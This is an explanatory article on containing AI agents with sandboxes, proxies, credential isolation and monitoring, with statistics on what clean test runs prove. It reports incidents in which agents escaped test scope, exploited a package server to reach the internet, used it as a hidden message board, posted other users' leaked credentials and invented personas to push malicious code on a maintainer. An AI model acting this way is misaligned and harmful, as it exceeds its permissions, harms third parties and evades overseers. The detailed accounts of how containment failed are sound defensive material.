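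The runs were not independent either. Four of the six runs came from a single evaluation, so the rate for that evaluation must have been higher than average, perhaps much higher. Counting incidents instead of runs gives 3 in 141,006, or about 1 in 47,000.

The September assessment makes the original figure out of date. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the January incident was among them. There are now seven known runs, but Anthropic doesn't give the size of the missed set. The rate is close to 7 in 141,006, or about 1 in 20,100, if that set was small, and lower if it was large.

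Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The search deliberately included many tests unrelated to hacking, as well as training runs and logs from subsidiary agents. Most of those transcripts were never likely to produce such an incident, so dividing seven by 481 million would not give a meaningful incident rate. The search is better evidence that Anthropic has found its serious cases than of how often such incidents occur, though it relied on automatic filters and on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the filters picked out.

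Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run and often after hundreds of turns. A tester who reads only the start of each transcript would therefore miss most of them.

### Internet access given on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a real attacker. AISI found that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test and targeted real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

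In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

AISI wrongly assumed that the agents would use the internet for the task and leave other people alone, although nothing forced them to. It had not told them to avoid social engineering, because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. This is convention drift in which the contained agent changed. An operator who replaces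 an agent's model with a newer one should therefore review every assumption about the agent's behaviour, even if the sandbox stays the same.

AISI's 10 in 122, about 8%, is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate, but the two figures aren't closely comparable. Every AISI run had internet access, and the count includes failed attempts. The task was also hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without exceeding its scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

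The ten runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages telling others working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Some runs might have stayed within scope without this help. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected (21%), compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for other tests, because there were so few runs and they influenced one another.

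### A package server that carried messages

OpenAI's July incident included a software flaw and a broken convention, both involving the same server. OpenAI (2026) says that its test environment allowed network access only for installing software packages, through a server that OpenAI hosted itself. Agents used a previously unknown flaw in this server to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

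The messages had begun two months earlier. According to OpenAI's later technical report, an agent in a training run in May needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the server became a message board. They exchanged messages "without exploiting a vulnerability", using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them to fetch packages.

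Only the message board is a clear failure of a convention. If the server had worked exactly as its makers intended, it would have blocked the agents from the internet but still stored their notes, because it was designed to store files for clients with valid credentials. OpenAI had assumed that the agents would use the server only for packages. Most clients of a package server follow that custom, but nothing required the agents to.

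OpenAI also assumed that another company's software didn't have the flaw, which Common Criteria would treat as an assumption about the surroundings. But a flaw differs from a permitted use in who can fix it. The server's maker can correct a flaw, and the limit then works as designed. Correcting flaws won't stop a use that the software is supposed to allow, so the operator has to remove the permission or the function. In the terms used for allowlists, OpenAI had granted a capability without listing everything it included.

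In early July, after agents had compromised the server and caused an outage, OpenAI withdrew the shared credentials from new workloads and restricted the requests that agents could make. Like a denylist, these changes closed one path but left the others open, and within days agents were leaving notes through another of the server's ordinary functions.

The two failures also involved different limits. OpenAI had built a mechanism to keep agents off the internet. It also ran each test in its own container, which should have kept the runs apart, but nothing prevented one run from leaving information on the shared server for the next. The agents used the message board to pass on credentials and techniques, which helped later runs go further than they might have alone.

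Most of the messages concerned tasks that the agents couldn't complete. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Several of the Claude incidents also began after an agent lost its target or failed to make progress with it. A test that gives agents only solvable tasks will therefore be a much weaker test of the conventions meant to contain them.

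People at OpenAI saw signs of the message board well before July. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using it. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert connected the activity to a test in which agents were using the server to exchange messages, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't recognise the significance of the messages at the time.

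The delay affected the agents as well as the server. The internal model behind most of the July activity had trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI found that training sometimes rewarded its agents for using infrastructure in unintended ways, and that the agents probed their surroundings more often as one training run went on. An unnoticed gap in a training environment can therefore make an agent more likely to look for gaps in its next environment.

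## Replacing a convention with an enforced limit

OpenAI's agents could use a package server as a message board because only convention restricted it to packages. A builder who finds a convention like this has five ways to deal with it. The table lists them from strongest to weakest, starting with the one that relies least on other software.

| Choice | Example | Main cost | What it still trusts |
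|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the need for the assumption | Keep the user's credentials outside the agent's environment | Something outside has to add them to each request | The component that holds them and the services that receive them |
| Enforce it beneath the program | Leave no network route except through the proxy | Software that needs another route stops working | The isolation layer and the proxy |
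| Check it at the point of use | Accept only requests that carry the session's own credential | A delay on each request, and often access to encrypted content | The checking code and its rules |
| Freeze it | Pin software to reviewed versions and hashes | Somebody has to review and install every update | The reviewed version and any online service it calls |
| Keep it as a hint and limit the loss | Act on a tool's read-only label, but give the tool a copy of the data | The convention can still fail | The operator's estimate of what a failure would cost |

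The strongest choice isn't always available. An operator can't freeze a tool that runs on someone else's server, or remove the network from an agent whose work needs it, so most designs combine several choices.

### Keeping credentials out of reach

In February 2026, Anthropic tested what happens when an attacker deceives the user instead of the agent. A researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. The prompt included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, safeguards that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them.

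Agents often need to use an account, though. Several systems handle this with a proxy outside the agent's environment that adds the credential to each outgoing request. Docker does this for its sandboxes, so the credential never enters them. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the agent fake credentials. A supervisor, the program that applies the operator's policy, swaps in the real ones only when a request goes to an approved service.

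To add a credential, the proxy has to decrypt requests, which some programs don't accept. Docker's *Network policies* describes a bypass for such programs, but the proxy can't inspect bypassed traffic or add credentials to it. The agent can also misuse an account through any request the proxy approves. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that a service may also accidentally repeat a credential in its reply.

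An agent without access to its operator's credentials can still find credentials that other people have exposed. According to OpenAI, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset during the July incident and posted them to the message board for other agents.

### Enforcing a limit beneath the program

An enforcing layer has to run somewhere the agent can't change, even if the agent takes over everything in its own environment. Builders can choose from four main kinds of layer, and each one reduces what the guarantee depends on.

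The lightest enforced limit is an operating-system sandbox. The agent's programs run on the computer's ordinary kernel, the core of the operating system, which restricts their use of files and the network. Claude Code's sandbox works this way on macOS and Linux. The agent can read files and write inside its workspace, but it has no network access by default. Anthropic reports that this sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure prevented harm, but fewer prompts should help users read the remaining ones more carefully. One weak point is the process that decides whether to sandbox each command. A planted instruction or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

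*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for the many short commands that agents run. Sandlock creates a new process and loads into the kernel every rule it can settle in advance, such as which folders the process may read. The process starts the agent's command only once a supervisor outside the sandbox is ready. Some rules depend on details that appear only while the command runs, such as the address it tries to contact. In those cases, the kernel pauses the command and passes the request to the supervisor. If Sandlock can't decide safely, it blocks the operation. It also won't start on a kernel too old to support its rules.

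Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's start-up time. In a database test, it ran as fast as an unsandboxed program, while a Docker container ran at about 76% of that speed. All ten of the developers' checks on permitted and forbidden actions gave the right result, but ten checks don't show that Sandlock would withstand a determined attack. The guarantee also depends entirely on the host's kernel being secure. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine instead when one computer runs hostile programs from different customers.

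An ordinary container gives a program its own files but shares the host's kernel. gVisor adds its own kernel layer to handle the container's system calls, so the agent's code has less contact with the host's kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers for code that Claude runs in claude.ai. Each session gets a temporary file system, and the code can't access the user's computer. This limits the damage Claude can do, but also the work it can do, because no workspace persists between sessions. Wang and Zheng add that gVisor slows system calls and doesn't suit some build tools.

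A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, so an agent that controls this kernel would still have to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the machine, to reach the host. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork because it doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. The machine can access only two folders on the host, the one the user selects and Claude's settings folder. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms operate outside its kernel, so they would still work if an agent took full control inside the machine.

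Anthropic later moved parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine. At first the whole agent ran inside, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. The agent's control loop now runs outside, and only the code it executes runs inside. Anthropic also moved local tool servers outside, because they were hard to audit inside and some needed to work with other software on the computer. Administrators now have to decide which of these servers to trust. Isolation has also prevented companies' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic offers exported logs instead, but acknowledges that they don't replace live monitoring.

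Stripped-down virtual machines, called microVMs, avoid much of the start-up delay of full ones. Wang and Zheng's comparison gives start-up times of about 100 milliseconds for the microVM Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for a Docker container run without administrator rights. The paper describes benchmarks only for Sandlock and Docker, so the Firecracker and gVisor figures are rough, but they suggest that a system with stronger isolation needn't start more slowly.

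*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM for running Claude Code on a Mac that is designed to feel like working without a sandbox. It shares the current folder automatically, so the agent can change or destroy anything in it. Network ports the agent opens also appear on the host, where they could expose a malicious service. The user can cut off all internet access except to Anthropic's API, but can't allow other specific destinations. Prasakis compared features but not speed, and nobody has formally reviewed the software's security yet.

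All these designs trust the host. A confidential virtual machine uses processor features to protect its memory from the host's operating system and hypervisor. This alone doesn't protect a supervisor that shares the machine with the agent, so Airlock puts the agent and the supervisor in two separate confidential machines. The agent's machine has no usable network or storage device. When the agent opens a connection, the request goes to the supervisor's machine, which checks it against the policy, opens the connection itself and relays the data. File requests follow the same path. The policy still applies even if the agent takes over its own kernel. The supervisor's machine also sends its logs to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones.

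Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times each. With Airlock, the average task time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Local work took 33% longer, but users would notice this less because the agent spends most of each task waiting for the model. In a separate test, data moved between the agent and the supervisor 51–70% more slowly. The ledger added another 4% to task time. No commercial processor yet had the Arm features that Airlock needs, so the researchers used a development board that imitates them in software.

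Airlock's guarantee depends on the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine. The prototype adds about 12,600 lines of code, roughly 9,500 of which run in the firmware or the supervisor's machine. The guarantee does not cover physical attacks, denial of service or the misuse of approved services.

### What Docker's network policy leaves to the operator

Docker runs each agent sandbox in a microVM. According to Docker's *Local policy*, traffic can leave the sandbox only through a proxy on the host, which checks every outbound request. Programs inside the sandbox can't avoid the proxy by ignoring a setting. But the protection also depends on the proxy's rules, and Docker has changed the defaults.

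In an earlier, experimental version, a new sandbox could reach the whole internet except private networks and similar addresses. In the newer version, the user chooses one of three presets. Open allows all traffic. Balanced blocks traffic by default but allows common developer sites, including code hosts and cloud services. Locked Down blocks everything the user hasn't allowed, including the service that runs the agent's model. The proxy is equally hard to bypass under all three presets, but under Open it lets everything through. The University of Cambridge suggests starting with Balanced and widening access deliberately.

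An operator can also end up with a different policy from the one they wrote:

- A company's central policy replaces the rules a user has set locally, which then have no effect.
- According to Docker's *Manage cloud network policy*, locally added rules don't transfer when a sandbox moves to Docker's cloud.
- If a sandbox has no list of permitted destinations, its account's default applies. Docker now refuses everything by default, but older accounts still permit whatever no rule blocks.

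The list of blocked protocols can change. *Local policy* states that no rule can unblock UDP, which programs use to send data without first setting up a connection, but another Docker page describes experimental support for UDP traffic that follows the network policy. An operator whose guarantee includes "no UDP traffic" needs to check whether the installed version allows it.

### OpenAI's research network after July 2026

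Blocking direct access to the internet isn't enough if an agent can still get there indirectly. On 9 July, an OpenAI agent gained full control of the virtual machine that held its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. The outbound network controls blocked that attempt, but they allowed the agent to contact a package server, and it got out through flaws in that server.

OpenAI has since been rebuilding the network to restrict outbound traffic from its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations and to close indirect paths through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed direct or indirect internet access, except to a service that supplies cached content to tasks that need it. Their code must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster. Other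 controls are meant to prevent a workload, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach.

The ban on indirect access follows Lampson's rule that anything a confined program calls must be either confined or trusted. OpenAI now also has to trust the cached-content service. That service needs as much scrutiny as the package server, because in May agents used OpenAI's existing web cache to write to Hugging Face with other people's exposed credentials.

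Two layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each layer fails against one attack in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail against one in 10,000. If a single faulty setting controls both, they fail together against one in 100, and the extra layer adds nothing. OpenAI's report accordingly calls for several independent controls for each security objective. It doesn't give figures for how much speed or work is lost because of the new network.

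### How many people use a sandbox

An isolation layer protects only the people who turn it on. Prasakis surveyed 80 people online, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were running their agents in an isolated environment, seven had stopped doing so, and 35 had never tried.

The survey was informal. Respondents came from Prasakis's professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis therefore expects sandbox use to be lower among the wider public. The survey may also have missed some use. Seven of the 35 people who had never tried a sandbox said the one built into their agent was sufficient, so some of them were probably running it.

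Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it and 11 didn't know of a good option. A vendor can reach those who had never considered it by turning a sandbox on by default. The 33 current and former users complained most often about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work and sharing files. These problems are hard to avoid, because a sandbox is supposed to separate the agent from the user's files and services.

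### Checking, freezing and limiting the loss

Requests sent through a proxy can still be harmful. Cowork's added proxy accepts only the session's own token and checks each request when the agent makes it. The timing matters because a program may be able to change a value between the check and the action. To prevent this, Sandlock's supervisor copies a connection's destination once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection. In Wang and Zheng's test, this raised the median time for a short exchange from 20 to 55 microseconds. A call to a model takes at least a tenth of a second, so users won't notice the difference.

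Operators can also inspect a tool's output before the model reads it, as Anthropic recommends. If an instruction planted in that output leads the agent to send data out, the call is logged only as successful and authorised. The inspection relies on a classifier, which adds a delay and will miss some attacks.

Freezing works best for software that an operator can copy. SideKernel pins its kernel and base file system to hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the content changes. Sandlock freezes network addresses by looking up each permitted hostname once, when the sandbox starts, and keeping the result. This rules out wildcards, and a service that changes its address during a long run will presumably become unreachable. Pinned software keeps its known flaws until somebody updates it, and a pinned tool can still start to behave differently, as the ProbeID study found.

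If a convention has to stay, the operator can at least limit the damage if it fails. Cowork can share a folder so that the agent can read and write files but not delete them. Docker can give the agent a private copy of a code repository and make the original read-only. Sandlock can hold back file changes until the user accepts or discards them, though it can't recall data already sent over the network. Anthropic advises running unreviewed remote tools on fake data first.

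### The dispute over hints

Abdollahi and colleagues argue that safeguards inside a model give no firm guarantee, so builders must treat the agent as potentially malicious and enforce policy outside it. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock lets the application that started an agent see which command the agent is about to run. They call this a signal rather than a boundary, because hostile code can disguise a command. But the application can respond to the signal by cutting off the network for the rest of the run, and Sandlock then enforces that decision.

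Model Context Protocol (2026) defends tool annotations for another purpose, helping a client decide when to ask the user for approval. If an agent has permission to delete files in a folder, a sandbox won't stop it from deleting one the user wants to keep, but an annotation from a trusted server can prompt the client to ask first. Annotations can also help after a call. For instance, once a tool has brought in outside content, the client could require more approvals for the rest of the session.

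According to the protocol's maintainers, developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxing, while companies want more labels than the protocol offers. So far, no client shows the existing labels in its approval prompts or lets users filter tools by them. The nearest equivalent is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users have turned on.

These views mostly concern different threats. Enforcement protects against an agent or tool that doesn't cooperate, and Airlock's guarantee explicitly excludes the intent behind permitted actions. Annotations help with unwanted actions inside the boundary when the server is honest, and the maintainers don't offer them as enforcement.

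The views do conflict when a hint removes a check, as when a client skips an approval because a tool is labelled read-only. The client has then replaced a control with a convention. This may be reasonable for a company's own server behind a login, but it is much harder to defend for a server run by a stranger.

Another objection is that enforcement code fails too, as Anthropic found. The hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor it used proved dependable, but its custom allowlist proxy let a user's files out through an approved domain. Anthropic now advises builders to be wary of custom components.

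That incident supports the advice less than it first appears to. The proxy checked destinations correctly, but its rule was too broad. A well-tested proxy with the same rule would also have let the files out. Anthropic fixed the problem with another custom proxy. Standard software also fails, as OpenAI's commercial package server did.

The advice is still sound for new systems. Sandlock has about 7,000 lines, Airlock adds more code, and neither has faced the years of attacks that hardened the older layers. A cautious builder would use an established layer for the main boundary and use custom code only for narrow checks that fail closed.

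### Proxy use, from convention to enforced limit

The first convention listed was the assumption that every program in the sandbox reads the proxy variables and uses the proxy. A builder can replace it with an enforced limit in five steps.

1. Remove every network route except the one to the proxy. A program that ignores the variables then fails to connect. Blaxel offers this as a separate setting, which the operator can turn on only when creating a sandbox.
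2. Put the proxy and its rules outside the agent's environment. Docker runs its proxy on the host, and Airlock uses a separate virtual machine.
3. Block or inspect all other kinds of traffic, including IPv6, UDP and name lookups. Willison, in *httpjail*, describes an experimental tool that isolates a program's network access and checks its web requests, but permits all name lookups by default.
4. Refuse destinations by default and permit only those the work needs.
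5. Check each request's method, path and credential as well as its destination.

With an enforced limit, software that can't use a proxy loses network access, programs have to accept certificates, and somebody has to maintain a list. But the guarantee no longer depends on whether the programs in the sandbox follow a convention.

The table below lists the remaining assumptions. The first three support the claim that all traffic passes through the proxy. The rest matter if the operator also claims that data can't leave except to approved services that handle it safely.

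| Remaining assumption | Who has to keep it true | What the builder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel or hypervisor keeps the agent inside | Makers of the operating system, hypervisor and processor | Add a second layer that fails for different reasons |
| The agent can't change the proxy or its rules | The operator and the proxy's developers | Run the proxy in a separate machine |
| No tool server, shared folder or open port offers another way out | The operator and the owners of connected software | Remove these paths or put them behind the proxy |
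| The rules in force are the ones the operator intended | The operator, and the vendor that sets the defaults | Save the settings and compare them after each update |
| The proxy interprets every request correctly | The proxy's developers | Use well-tested software and refuse unclear requests |
| Nobody exempts a program from inspection because it rejects the proxy's certificate | Developers and administrators | Refuse exemptions, or record each one as a separate assumption |
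| A permitted name still leads to the same service | The domain's owner and the name-lookup system | Fix the address for each session |
| A permitted service does nothing harmful with what it receives | The service's owner | Narrow the permitted requests and keep sensitive data out of the sandbox |

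## Testing a guarantee and stating what it depends on

Each assumption the builder cannot enforce needs a check that stops the run and notifies a named person when it fails. A missing result has to count as a failure too. Otherwise, a check that has crashed or that somebody has switched off looks the same as one that passed.

OpenAI concluded from its July incident that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once". An invariant is a property that must stay true while a system changes. According to OpenAI, gaps often come from human error, from engineers who don't realise that security depends on what they are changing, or from several unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks. A review of any single change would miss gaps caused by a combination of changes, so the operator has to keep testing the whole environment.

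### Before each run

The most direct check is to try to reach forbidden destinations from inside the sandbox just before the agent starts. The operator needs a test for each kind of traffic, including IPv6, UDP and name lookups, and for each shared service the agent can reach. The best destinations are machines the operator owns, because the operator can check whether traffic arrived there instead of relying on an error message inside the sandbox. The check should also confirm that one permitted destination is reachable, since a network that is down would pass every other test.

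In July, Anthropic listed three checks that could have exposed its open connection sooner: validating every internet path before the tests, monitoring the logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Only the first could have found the fault before an agent used it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer, the environment's configuration. Anthropic now asks outside testers of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that configuration before every evaluation. By default, the environment may connect only to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the environment.

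These testers should also let the model look for weaknesses before the real runs begin. The model first analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The attempt runs under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This can reveal escape routes that the author of a fixed check didn't think of.

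Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, and it now wants to revalidate each environment before each run. An operator with similar deadlines should automate the checks that a run must pass before it starts.

The check itself needs testing as well. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks evaluators to measure how often their procedure succeeds against a model known to have the dangerous ability. For containment, the equivalent is a copy of the environment with one route deliberately left open to a machine the operator owns. Let q₁ be the chance that the check raises an alarm when a route is open, and q₀ the chance that it does so when every route is closed. A clean result then multiplies the odds of an open route by:

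(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

With Kaur's illustrative values of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds fall to one-ninth of their previous value. If the check covers so few routes that q₁ is 0.2, the odds fall by only 11%.

An operator can use the same method to decide how much evidence to require. Suppose that wrongly trusting a boundary would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and that the odds of a fault start out even. Clean results must then reduce the odds by a factor of at least 100. Two independent checks of the better kind reduce them by a factor of 81, so the operator needs three. Running one check three times isn't enough, because it would probably miss the same open route each time.

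### After a change

When someone approves a tool, the operator can save its name, description, input format and annotations. The client then compares the live definition with the saved one at the start of each session and suspends the tool if they differ. Kraishan recommends that the public MCP registry start storing tool definitions and publish the differences between versions in a machine-readable form.

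In the meantime, a client can record a server's host and the fingerprint of its package on first use, and tell the user if either changes. This method detects only later changes, so the first version still needs a proper review. Kraishan also proposes requiring the user's consent again if the server moves to a different host. Operators can apply the same rule to anything an approval relied on, including the agent's model, the allowlist and a supplier's default settings.

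Repeated approval takes time, and reviewers make mistakes. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software and the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and misconfiguration, and each repaired one had to pass a new review before returning to training. Some flawed environments still stayed in use too long because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. An operator could also require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person check it.

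### While the agent runs

An operator who has listed the expected traffic can set an alert for everything else, including unusual amounts of data going to a permitted destination. AISI discovered its incident through such an alert on the morning of 28 July, when data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, so AISI is now introducing monitoring that follows each evaluation and can block an action as it happens.

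Cybersecurity tests are especially hard to monitor because the agents are supposed to attack things. Irregular found that most existing classifiers flag attacks that are part of the exercise. Rules about where traffic can go avoid part of this problem, because attacks on simulated and real machines may look alike but go to different addresses. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task should touch, and automated probes that regularly test whether the controls work.

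Somebody also has to act on the alert. In June, OpenAI let a test continue after an alert. Under its new procedure, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default in June, when stopping needed a justification. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. It says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it is easier to detect an incident after studying it.

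### What clean results prove

Suppose that each run has the same chance p of breaching the boundary, and that the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a completely clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works well when n is above about 30. Establishing a bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs, or exactly 2,995 by Kaur's calculation. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. The test shows only that a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure.

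A few tests without a breach are weak evidence that containment works. After OpenAI rebuilt its package server on 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet again. Even if those three attempts had been independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would have been 63%. A few thousand runs can also miss a rare fault. Irregular's incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and at that rate there is at least a 74% chance that 3,000 runs would include no incidents.

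At 20 runs a day, 3,000 runs take 150 days, and the calculation assumes that p stays the same throughout. If an update changes the environment after day 100, the first 2,000 runs tested the old environment, and the remaining 1,000 support a bound of only about 1 in 333.

Running the tests faster doesn't necessarily help, because runs in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction for this:

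effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each group, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 to 1. For 3,000 runs spread over ten environments, 300 in each, with ρ = 0.1, the effective number of runs is about 97, which raises the bound from 0.1% to roughly 3%. This is only a first approximation, and Kaur recommends a fuller statistical model for a published bound. If a single network setting determines whether all runs in an environment fail or none do, ρ is 1 and the 300 runs count as one.

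Medical researchers have the same difficulty when nobody in a trial reports a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If a log review detects only a share s of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × s), so a review that misses half of them doubles the number of clean runs needed for the same bound. Anthropic's first search for incidents, for example, missed one of the four.

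The bound also covers only the behaviours tested in the runs. Kaur points out that failures may be concentrated in cases that are rare in the test but common in use. A clean test is then no evidence of the failure rate in use unless the operator can justify a link between the two. For example, 3,000 routine coding tasks provide little evidence about an agent that keeps searching for gaps after a refusal.

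Testing with such an agent produces fewer trials than it seems to. If each attempt builds on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts. Repeated campaigns count separately only if each starts without information from the others. OpenAI's agents would not have met this condition, because they left techniques on the package server for later runs. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test, so a clean result is weaker evidence.

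### How long conventions last

A simple illustration shows why old test results lose value. Suppose that a guarantee depends on ten independent conventions, and that each has a 1% chance of changing in any month. These figures are invented. The chance that all ten survive a year is:

0.99^(10 × 12) = 0.99^120 ≈ 0.30

The 150-day test would also be at risk, because there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one of the ten changes before it is complete. The chance that all ten stay unchanged for five months is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

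Conventions that share a supplier or a default setting may change together, which alters the result.

| How the ten conventions change | Chance that all survive a year |
|---|---|
| Independently | 30% |
| In two groups of five, with each group changing together | 79% |
| All together | 89% |
| Independently, plus a further 1% monthly chance that a shared supplier changes all ten | 27% |

The 79% and 89% are less reassuring than they look, because each of the first three rows still averages about 1.1 changed conventions by the end of the year. When all ten change together, a single event can defeat the main control and its backups, so an operator should record which assumptions depend on the same company, setting or administrator.

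Since some change is likely, the operator also needs to notice it quickly. If a convention is equally likely to change at any time between two checks, the change goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. That is about six months with a yearly review and 12 hours with a daily check, if the check can detect the change.

### Writing the claim

Computer scientists use assume–guarantee reasoning to verify large systems one part at a time. They write down what each part assumes about the others and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold, then check that another part guarantees each assumption. Anthropic assumed that Irregular's machines were offline, and comparing lists of the two companies' assumptions and guarantees would probably have exposed the misunderstanding.

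"The agent has no internet access" is a bare claim. Written out in full, it might look like this, with invented details:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | During a run, no program in the agent's virtual machine can exchange data with anything outside the test network, except the model's API |
| Mechanism | The machine's only network route leads to a proxy on a separate host, which accepts only API requests that carry the session's credential |
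| Assumptions | The five in the next table |
| Evidence | The connection check passed before all 600 runs and raised an alarm in a copy with an open route; network logs show no unexpected traffic, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.5% if the runs were independent |
| Not tested | An agent that has taken control of the virtual machine's kernel |
| Action if an assumption fails | End all runs, isolate the machines and notify anyone affected; only the head of security may approve a restart |

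Each assumption then has an owner, a check and a review date.

| Assumption | Owner | Check | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypervisor keeps the agent inside its virtual machine | Infrastructure lead | Supervised escape test after each update | 1 March 2027 |
| No other network route exists, including through shared services | Network lead | Connection check before each run | 1 February 2027 |
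| The supplier's settings match the agreed set-up | Evaluation lead, with a named engineer at the supplier | Comparison of live and agreed settings before each run | 15 January 2027 |
| Tool definitions match the approved versions | Tools lead | Comparison at the start of each session | 1 February 2027 |
| The API does not pass data to other accounts or addresses | Security lead, with the API's operator | Test requests that the proxy or the API should refuse | 15 January 2027 |

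If anything an assumption relies on changes, the operator should review the assumption before the scheduled date. If a review date passes without a review, the operator should stop making the claim until somebody has done one. A review tied to each new model would have prompted AISI to reconsider open internet access sooner.

The evidence entry needs enough detail for a reader to recalculate the bound. Kaur's reporting template for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, covers what counted as one trial, how many there were, how many failed and how strongly they were correlated. Such details are rare. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. If a failure is too rare for any feasible number of tests to rule out, Kaur recommends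 saying so and naming the other evidence for the claim.

Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the agent's prompt instead of "You do not have internet access", which would be false if the network turned out to be open. The instruction would still make sense in that case.
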